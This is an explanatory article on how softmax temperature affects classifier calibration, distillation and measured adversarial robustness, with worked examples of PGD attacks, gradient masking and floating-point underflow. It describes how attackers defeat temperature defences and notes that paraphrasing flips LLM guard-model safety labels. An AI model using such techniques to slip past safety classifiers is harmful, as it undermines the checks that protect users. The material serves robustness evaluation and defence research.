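# Softmax temperature and the adversarial robustness of classifiers

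## Temperature, adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A neural-network classifier gives each class a score, and a final step called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A number called the temperature sets how sharply those probabilities favour the class with the highest score. Engineers mostly adjust it to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, or to train a small model from a large one. Some researchers have also changed it to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. Classifiers with an altered temperature have often done very well in tests of this protection, but in the best-known cases this was because the attack used in the test had stopped working, and a better attack still found adversarial examples.

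### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The scores that go into the softmax are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on, one per class. They can be any real numbers. The softmax takes the exponential of each and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The temperature T divides the logits before any of this happens. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it, the probability of class i is

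softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and T is normally 1.

For example, a three-class classifier might give an image the logits (5, 1, 0), where the first class is correct. At T = 1 the probabilities are about (0.976, 0.018, 0.007). At T = 100 the scaled logits are (0.05, 0.01, 0), and the probabilities are nearly equal, at about (0.343, 0.330, 0.327). The ratio between any two probabilities is exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their logits. The first two logits differ by 4, so the correct class is exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as the second class at T = 1, but only exp(0.04), or about 1.04, times as probable at T = 100.

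The first class still has the highest probability in both cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that changing the temperature never changes the predicted class. As T grows, the probabilities approach an even split, and as T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rises with temperature. They also proved that dividing by a temperature is the only linear adjustment to a trained model's logits that leaves its predictions unchanged. Their formulas follow the common convention of using the inverse temperature β = 1/T, so a β of 0.01 means a T of 100.

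Temperature does change the loss. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In the example it is about 0.025 at T = 1 and about 1.07 at T = 100, although the image, the network and the answer are the same. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas most attacks adjust the image to increase it.

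### What temperature is ordinarily for

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their time were badly overconfident, and that adjusting T alone corrected most of this. They trained each network at T = 1, froze its weights, and then chose the T that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out validation images. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, this average gap fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Accuracy stayed the same because the change in T did not alter any of the predicted classes.

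Distillation uses temperature during training. Hinton and colleagues wanted a small network to learn from a large one, including from the small probabilities the large one gives to wrong classes. The large network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot. At T = 1 both probabilities are too close to zero to influence training, so distillation uses a higher temperature to increase them. The large network labels the training data with these softened probabilities, and the small network trains to match them at the same temperature. The small network is then used at T = 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained on soft labels at T = 20.

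In distillation, gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part of the loss by T² when they combine it with the loss on ordinary labels. Any method that relies on gradients has to account for this rescaling by temperature. In the same year, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) used distillation at high temperature as a defence against adversarial examples.

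A third use of temperature, now the most familiar, is to control how randomly a language model chooses the next word. It is the same T in the same formula, but this use is unrelated to adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from a natural input x is at most a small number ε. The limit is meant to keep the true class the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog.

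Distance usually means one of the ℓₚ norms:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε, but every pixel may change by that much.
- The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.
- The ℓ₀ norm counts how many pixels have changed, by whatever amount.

A value of ε is meaningful only for a given norm and dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for comparing defences. For CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, it allows an ε of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ₂. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ limit is eight brightness levels per colour channel. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255.

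The attacker's goal also varies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted ones and papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, because those choices make their results stronger. A model that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted attack.

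Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access with the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A white-box attacker facing a temperature defence knows T, has a private copy of the network, and can set T to any value in that copy.

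Carlini and colleagues call the specification of an attacker's goal, limit and knowledge a threat model. They concede that small ℓₚ changes poorly match what real attackers do. They study these changes anyway because a classifier that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its ℓ∞ version as

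xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y is the correct class and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of that number, as +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel then moves by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and keeps moving the same way reaches the limit in four steps. Attackers usually run the procedure several times, each from a random point within the limit.

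Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, a very small gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero does not move it.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is an older attack that takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that PGD's longer search was worth the extra computation. For each of several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. They then used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from new adversarial examples generated throughout training. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

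The conjecture assumes that the gradients point toward adversarial examples. The L in the formula is normally the cross-entropy of softmax(z/T), so the temperature is part of the loss that PGD maximizes, although it doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard under ℓₚ limits even for networks with a single layer. The figure people report as robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack, and it can only overestimate the true value.

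Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 images in a test set, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of them. True robust accuracy is at most 60%, because each of those 400 failures can be checked. The other 600 images may have no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, or the attack may have failed to find one. If a better attack succeeds on 900 images, measured robust accuracy drops to 10% even though the classifier hasn't changed. A measured robust accuracy of 60% can therefore come from a weak attack on a fragile classifier or a strong attack on a more robust one.

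There are also lower bounds, which come from mathematical certificates that no adversarial example lies within a given distance. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of the leaderboard because they often severely understate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

The upper bound can be very loose, because versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same computing budget. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks over a range of ε. On CIFAR-10, one refinement of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Anyone using the weaker version would have overestimated the robustness of every defence they tested. Cinà and colleagues attribute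 such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

Because a single attack can fail, it is safer to run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives them all. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines four attacks for this purpose and reports classifiers on which one attack failed dramatically while another worked well. Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the true value may still be lower.

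Researchers can also measure robustness without a fixed ε, using the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds, and researchers report the average or median distance over the test set. This measure has the same bias, because a poor search overestimates the distance.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Attacks can fail for many reasons, such as too few steps or a bug. In gradient masking, the defence itself causes the failure by depriving attacks of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the set of adversarial changes does not shrink merely because gradient-based searches of it fail.

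Zero gradients may make a classifier look robust even if its designer did not intend this. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports classifiers for voting data that, after training, often gave outputs of exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1]. During attacks on two of the network types, the gradient was computed as zero, which the paper attributes to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. These classifiers looked robust because PGD had no gradient to follow.

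Masking has been common even in peer-reviewed work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. The nine also included the adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure, showing that robustness to these attacks is possible and that the tests can detect it.

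An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Against a temperature defence, an adaptive attacker might undo the division by T in their own copy of the network, or use a margin loss, which compares logits directly and skips the softmax. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without adaptive attacks to be of very little use. But adaptive evaluations can still miss successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the later defences they studied using techniques already in the literature, although nearly all of these defences had come with adaptive evaluations. In many cases, the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

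One sign of gradient masking is that an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats PGD, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) made this comparison on a range of classifiers, using an attack that estimates the slope of the loss from small trial changes to the input. The attack did worse than PGD, as expected, on all but one type of model, and the exception was due to masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it "nontrivial" to tell a real gain in robustness from a mere increase in the difficulty of attacking, and acknowledges that a single defence may produce some of each.

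Suppose someone changes a classifier's temperature and its accuracy under PGD rises from 5% to 60%. The nearest adversarial examples may now be further from the inputs, or PGD may no longer be finding them.

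## Establishing where the temperature was changed

The 60% in that example is hard to interpret without knowing which temperature changed. The training temperature is the T in the loss used to train the network, the test temperature is the T in the deployed model, and the attack temperature is the T in the attacker's copy of the model. These can differ, and a claim that gives one value for "the temperature" may refer to any of them. If a classifier always outputs its top class, only changing the training temperature can change which inputs are adversarial. The test and attack temperatures affect only whether an attack finds those inputs.

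### A change at test time

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. For any positive T,

zᵢ > zⱼ exactly when zᵢ/T > zⱼ/T.

The softmax keeps this order too, so the class with the largest logit has the largest probability at every temperature. This argument doesn't depend on the input, so it holds for both natural and adversarial images. It also covers ties, because equal logits stay equal. Mattei and Loureiro handle ties by defining the prediction as the set of all classes that share the top value.

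Whether an input is an adversarial example depends only on its predicted class and its distance from a natural input. Changing T at test time does not change the predicted class, so it does not change the set of adversarial examples, the true robust accuracy, or the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

If the rise from 5% to 60% accuracy under PGD came from changing the temperature only at test time, true robust accuracy is still at most 5%, because the model still misclassifies the same altered images it misclassified at the old temperature. Anyone who saved those images can confirm this by running the model on them again at the new temperature.

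The proof requires all the logits of an input to share one temperature. Mattei and Loureiro's theorem shows that a linear adjustment Wz + b gives the same predicted class as z for every possible z only if W = βI + 1αᵀ and b = γ1, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, β is a positive number, α is a vector and γ is a number. The βI term multiplies every logit by β. The other terms add the same number to every logit, which the softmax cancels, so the adjustment is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/β to all the logits.

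If the temperature is 2 for the first class and 1 for the second, the logits (5, 4) become (2.5, 4), and the prediction changes from the first class to the second. A defence that sets a different temperature for each class can therefore change true robustness, even if its designers call it temperature scaling, but varying the temperature from input to input cannot change it as long as all of an input's logits are divided by the same positive value.

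*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) checked the invariance on six guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a language model's response is safe. A guard model gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and labels it safe if the score is at least 0.5. Rewording a response without changing its meaning sometimes moves the score across 0.5, which is called a label flip in the paper. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not attacks, but an adversarial example crosses the boundary in the same way. A score p corresponds to a logit of log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it. Dividing the logit by the temperature T does not change its sign, so temperature cannot create or remove a flip.

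Each model was scaled with the T that gave it the best calibration on validation data, and these values ranged from 0.96 to 5. The flip rates were identical with and without temperature scaling in all six models. In the smaller ShieldGemma model, where T was 5, paraphrasing flipped 63.64% of the responses labelled unsafe and 0.84% of those labelled safe, both before and after scaling.

Changing T alone can raise or lower robustness figures that are broken down by confidence. In the same experiment, Pinneri and Louizos also sorted responses into three groups by score, with an ambiguous group between 0.25 and 0.75. In that group, the same ShieldGemma model's flip rate fell from 51.35% to 3.00% after temperature scaling, although no label had changed. At T = 5 a score of 0.98 becomes about 0.69, so responses that the model had confidently called safe, and that rarely flipped, joined the ambiguous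 group and lowered its flip rate. In both Granite Guardian models, the average rate across the three groups rose instead, again without any change in labels.

### Thresholds and rejection

Some systems act on the probability itself, so the test temperature does change their decisions. For example, a guard model that passes only responses scoring at least 0.9 would pass one that scores 0.95 at T = 1 but block it at T = 2, where its score falls to 0.81.

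The same applies to classifiers that can decline to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as one that gives its prediction only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. The score is often the highest softmax probability. With that score and a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would classify the earlier example image, with logits (5, 1, 0), at T = 1 and decline to at T = 100.

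To fool such a system, an attacker has to raise its confidence in a wrong class above the threshold. Raising T without changing the threshold will stop many attacks, but will also make the system reject ordinary images that it classifies correctly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a fairer procedure. The evaluator first sets the threshold on unaltered images, so that the system rejects at most 1% of those it classifies correctly, and then runs a version of PGD that maximizes the confidence of the adversarial examples. If T changes, the evaluator has to reset the threshold by the same rule.

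With two classes, resetting the threshold cancels the change in T completely. Confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits, so T cannot alter which of two inputs is the more confident. With more classes it can. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns networks that answer from an intermediate layer once they are confident enough, gives an example with four classes:

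| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 |
| Image B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 |

Lowering T takes nearly all the probability from image B's three weak competing classes, but image A's one strong competing class scores almost as high as the top class and keeps much of its probability. A threshold of 0.42 accepts A and rejects B at T = 1, but no threshold does so at T = 0.3.

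Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, measured how much this matters in ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Cacioli defined confidence as the difference between the two highest probabilities, and measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.841 at T = 1, 0.830 at T = 2 and 0.789 at T of about 15, after which it levelled off. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that calibration methods like temperature scaling rarely change the order of inputs much, which fits the small drop at T = 2. Temperature defences, however, have used values as high as 100. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) reports that even ordinary temperature scaling, though it improved calibration, made networks worse at rejecting their own mistakes.

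The test temperature also affects how many adversarial inputs pass a confidence threshold. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran ten steps of PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against an adversarially trained network, and found that adjusting T let more of the altered images pass the same threshold. Lowering T has this effect because it raises the top probability of every input. This was an advantage in their system because the network still classified 53.58% of the altered images correctly and a second, learned score was used to catch the errors. In a system with only the confidence threshold, the same adjustment would let more errors through.

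Conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of plausible classes instead of one, is a related exception. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that raising T above 1 lowers the threshold that two common methods use to decide how many classes to include. The set can change even though the ranking of the classes stays the same.

### A change in training

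The last layer of a network usually computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before it. The softmax receives

z/T = (W/T)h + b/T.

A network with T = 100 and last-layer weights W and b gives exactly the same probabilities as one with T = 1 and weights W/100 and b/100. As long as nothing limits the size of these weights, a network can represent the same functions at every training temperature. A high T therefore does not make any more robust function available, but it can change which function training arrives at.

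Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, worked out how. If the network starts from the same weights, a higher T makes the scaled logits z/T smaller at the start, so the first probabilities are closer to even. A higher T also slows learning. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to W is (1/T)(p − y)hᵀ, where p holds the probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. One step on W with learning rate η changes the scaled logits by

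Δ(z/T) = −(η/T²) ‖h‖² (p − y).

The scaled logits at first change at a rate proportional to η/T², where η is the learning rate. One factor of 1/T comes from the gradient and the other from dividing the new logits by T. Agarwala and colleagues call η/T² the effective learning rate. They show that networks with the same effective rate and the same initial scaled logits learn almost identically at first, whatever their T. Raising T from 1 to 100 without changing η makes the scaled logits move 10,000 times more slowly at first.

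Multiplying the learning rate η by T² compensates for this only at the very start of training. Changing z/T by a given amount requires changing z by T times as much, which takes larger changes to the network's weights. The inner layers therefore change a lot early in training at high T, but may change little throughout training at low T. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Agarwala and colleagues tested, the best learning rate grew only in proportion to T.

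In their experiments, accuracy depended strongly on T but hardly at all on the initial size of the scaled logits, unless these were very large. The best T varied widely between designs. It was about 100 for a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalization (a technique that rescales values inside the network during training) and about 0.1 for one with it. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network rose from 76.51% to 77.37% at T of about 3.3. Above T = 100, training on CIFAR-10 became unstable, and average accuracy over ten runs was low even though the best runs did well. All these figures are for ordinary images, so they show that training temperature changes the learned function, but not whether it moves adversarial examples.

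*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures also made the outputs of the deeper layers collapse into fewer independent directions. The gradients in those layers then varied along fewer directions too, which made the collapse harder to reverse.

Temperature also changes how much training pushes down each wrong class. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, derive the gradients for each class. The push on a wrong class j is proportional to pⱼ/T, so each wrong class receives a share of the total in proportion to its probability. With the logits (5, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the shares are:

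| T | Second class (logit 1) | Third class (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 100 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

At low T, training concentrates on the wrong class with the largest logit, while at high T it treats all wrong classes nearly equally. Xuan and colleagues argue that this more balanced training helps. But the comparison holds the logits fixed, and in practice they grow during training. Once z/T reaches its usual size, training again treats the wrong classes unequally, so the difference between low and high T is greatest early in training.

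### Training at one temperature and running at another

The logits grow because training rewards confident, correct predictions. To reach the same low cross-entropy at T = 100 as at T = 1, a network needs the same z/T, so its logits z must be about 100 times larger. Agarwala and colleagues found that the scaled logits z/T ended up at a similar size for all values of T, except in poorly performing networks whose scaled logits had started very large.

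Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the growth in the logits. They trained one MNIST network normally and another by defensive distillation, a 2015 defence that trains at high temperature, using T = 100. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in the first network and 482 in the second, about 83 times as much, with standard deviations across images of 6.4 and 457.

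If a network trained at T = 100 also runs at T = 100, dividing the logits by T brings them back to their usual size, and the network's confidence is ordinary. In defensive distillation it runs at T = 1, and its confidence becomes extreme. An image that would have had the logits (5, 1, 0) now has something like (500, 100, 0), and the second class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network's confidence is then similar to that of an ordinary network run at T = 0.01.

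The same thing happens outside image classification. Dabre and Fujita (2020), in *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models*, trained translation models at temperatures up to 10 and ran them at T = 1. They multiplied the loss by T to offset the smaller gradients, and explain that the model learns logits that counter the division by T, so the probabilities at T = 1 are sharper than usual. With these sharper probabilities, choosing the most likely word at each step gave translations closer to those from beam search, which compares several candidate translations. For Vietnamese to English, the similarity rose from 53.4 to 86.7 on a 100-point scale as the training temperature went from 1 to 5.

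This mismatch can make a robustness test misleading even when its designers keep temperature out of the attack. Xuan and colleagues changed T only in training and ran both the evaluation and the attacks at T = 1, reasoning that this would leave the attack's gradients at full strength. They reported that networks trained at high temperatures were more accurate under PGD. But those networks had learned logits suited to the higher T, so their gradients are most likely to vanish at T = 1.

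The test temperature cannot change the predicted class, so a mismatch between the training and test temperatures does not itself add to true robustness. Any real gain has to come from the function the network learned, and it will remain when the attack runs at the training temperature.

### A change in the attack

A white-box attacker can set any temperature T in their own copy of a model without changing the class it predicts for any input, so an adversarial example found on the copy at T = 100 also fools the deployed model at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner used this against their own network, which was defensively distilled at T = 100. An existing attack had succeeded on 0.45% of images. After they divided the logits by 100 in their copy and made two other small changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4% against the same deployed network.

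Even an attacker who sees only the probabilities can change the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of the probabilities can replace the logits, because the two differ only by a constant that the softmax cancels. This works as long as the probabilities have not been rounded to zero.

The table below applies to classifiers that always answer with their top class. If a system rejects inputs or uses another threshold, changing the temperature at test time can affect its true robustness too.

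| Where T changed | Can true robustness change? | Can measured robustness change? |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | No. Every input keeps its predicted class. | Yes, if the attack uses the deployed model's probabilities or loss. |
| Training only, with the model run at T = 1 | Yes. Training may arrive at a different function. | Yes. After training at high T, oversized logits can stop an attack even if true robustness is the same. |
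| Training and test, at the same T | Yes, for the same reason. | Yes, but the scaled logits are about their usual size, so a gain is less likely to come from vanishing gradients. |
| Attack only | No. The deployed model is the same. | Yes, in either direction. The lowest figure is the tightest upper bound. |

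## Checking that the attack receives a usable gradient

Changing the softmax temperature can make PGD fail in two ways. The gradient may become exactly zero, and the attack stops moving. It may also point the wrong way, which is harder to notice because the attack keeps moving. Both problems follow from one formula, and an evaluator can detect them by recording a few numbers while the attack runs.

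### The gradient of the cross-entropy

For an image with correct class y, the cross-entropy at temperature T is

L = −z_y/T + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all classes. Its gradient with respect to the pixels has one term for the correct class and one for each wrong class j:

∇L = (1/T) [ (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ ]

Here the sum covers only the wrong classes, the p's are the probabilities at temperature T, and ∇zⱼ holds the rate at which class j's logit changes with each pixel. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives the same expression for T = 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes, and regrouping the terms gives

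∇L = (1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction in which wrong class j gains on the correct class fastest. The brackets depend on the network and the image, but not on T. Temperature affects the gradient through the factor 1/T, which changes only the gradient's length, and through the probabilities pⱼ, which weight the wrong classes.

With two classes, the gradient has only one term, the difference between the two logit gradients, so T changes its length but not its direction. With more classes, T also changes the direction, because the weights on the wrong classes shift with T as they do in training. At low T the gradient points towards the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit, and at high T it points in the average direction of all the wrong classes.

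The effect can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the logits are again (5, 1, 0), with the first class correct, and that brightening a certain pixel raises the second class's logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the third's at a rate of 2, both relative to the correct class's logit. At T = 1, the pixel's entry in the gradient is 0.0179 × 1 − 0.0066 × 2, or about +0.005. At T = 100, it is (0.330 × 1 − 0.327 × 2)/100, or about −0.003. PGD therefore brightens the pixel by the full step at T = 1 but darkens it by the full step at T = 100.

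The attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one. Neither pushing toward the runner-up nor averaging over all the wrong classes is always the better direction. The runner-up's logit is the closest to the correct class's, but it may respond weakly to changes in the image. Averaging avoids depending on the runner-up, but uses part of the allowed change on classes that have no chance of overtaking the correct one.

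### Why a short gradient can become no gradient

PGD's sign step discards the gradient's length, and the usual ℓ₂ version does the same by dividing the gradient by its length. In exact arithmetic, a gradient of length 10⁻¹⁷⁴ would be as useful as one of length 1, and changing the temperature of a two-class classifier would have no effect on PGD. In practice, a 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits, and values much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. These two limits affect different parts of the gradient.

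The limit on digits removes the correct class's term. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call it an absorption error when a number is too small to change the larger number it is added to. The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and computers round to the nearest such number, so adding a positive number below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 gives 1.

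Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show how this happens inside standard software, using the logits (9, −9, −9) with the first class correct:

1. The software subtracts the largest logit from all of them, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. This gives (0, −18, −18).
2. The exponentials are 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.
3. Their sum, 1.00000003, rounds to 1.
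4. The correct class's probability is therefore exactly 1, the loss is log 1 = 0, and p_y − 1 is 0 when it should be about −3 × 10⁻⁸.

The two wrong classes keep their probabilities of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ because the software never adds those numbers to 1 and stores the result. Their terms disappear only when the exponential underflows, meaning it becomes too small to store. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) calculates where this happens in three number formats. The table lists these thresholds beside those of Barron and colleagues for the correct class's term. The figures of 7.6 for half precision and 88 for bfloat16 follow from the same reasoning.

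| Number format | Logit gap at which p_y − 1 becomes zero | Logit gap at which a wrong class's probability becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | about 88 |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| Double precision (64-bit) | 36.7 | 744.4 |

These values are approximate. Barron and colleagues measure the correct class's lead over all the wrong classes combined, which is slightly smaller than the logit gap. The first 32-bit threshold is therefore a logit gap of about 17 with one strong competitor and at most about 19 with ten classes. In the last column, rounding raises 103.3 to about 104. Barron and colleagues give 88 for this threshold because 32-bit numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ have reduced precision, and some hardware and software replaces them with zero.

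Multiplying the logits (5, 1, 0) by larger and larger constants, which is the same as lowering T, removes the gradient piece by piece. The probabilities and p_y − 1 are shown as a 32-bit program computes them:

| Logits | Equivalent T | Logit gap | p_y − 1 | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 | −0.024 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| (25, 5, 0) | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
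| (125, 25, 0) | 0.04 | 100 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ or 0 | 0 |
| (500, 100, 0) | 0.01 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row every term is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Defensive distillation at T = 100 produces logits about as large as those in that row, and dividing them by 100 restores the values in the first row.

The error in the second row is harder to notice because few of the gradient's entries are zero, so the gradient looks normal after PGD takes its sign. When the gap is between about 17 and 104, the program computes Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ instead of Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), so the attack raises the logits of wrong classes but ignores the effect on the correct class's logit. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the correct class's at a rate of 3. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it raises the correct class's logit faster. Without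 the correct class's term, the attack brightens the pixel instead.

Double precision only partly fixes the gradient. At logits of (500, 100, 0), it can store the second class's probability of 10⁻¹⁷⁴, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the gap of 400 is far above the limit of 36.7, so the correct class's term is still missing. Barron and colleagues offer a better remedy, a rewritten cross-entropy that never adds the small exponentials to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, it keeps the correct class's term up to a gap of about 88, so it doesn't help at 400.

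### What brings the failure on earlier

The thresholds above apply to the gradient at the logits. As the gradient passes back to the pixels, it is multiplied by each layer's weights and other factors. If these factors are mostly below 1, a gradient just large enough to store at the logits can underflow before it reaches the pixels. Averaging the loss over a batch also divides each image's gradient by the batch size. A batch of 1,000 images therefore lowers the underflow threshold by log 1,000, or about 7.

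Other details of the code matter too:

- Some code clips each probability to a range such as 10⁻⁷ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ before taking the logarithm. A clipped value doesn't respond to small changes in the image, so its gradient is zero from a gap of about 16 onwards.
- An ℓ₂ attack squares the gradient's entries to find its length. In 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything below about 4 × 10⁻²³ is zero, so the computed length can be zero at a gap of about 52, half the usual threshold. Barron and colleagues avoided squaring in one of their training experiments for this reason.
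- In bfloat16, the correct class's term disappears at a gap of 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%. Many ordinary classifiers are that confident on most images, so an evaluator who runs a model in this format to save time should at least compute the loss in 32-bit.

Logits can also grow large without a temperature change. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems and found that, after a network reached 100% training accuracy, its updates mostly scaled up its logits. In each epoch, they counted the examples for which the computed sum of all the exponentials equalled the correct class's exponential. Test accuracy stopped improving when such examples began to appear, which happened earlier in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit.

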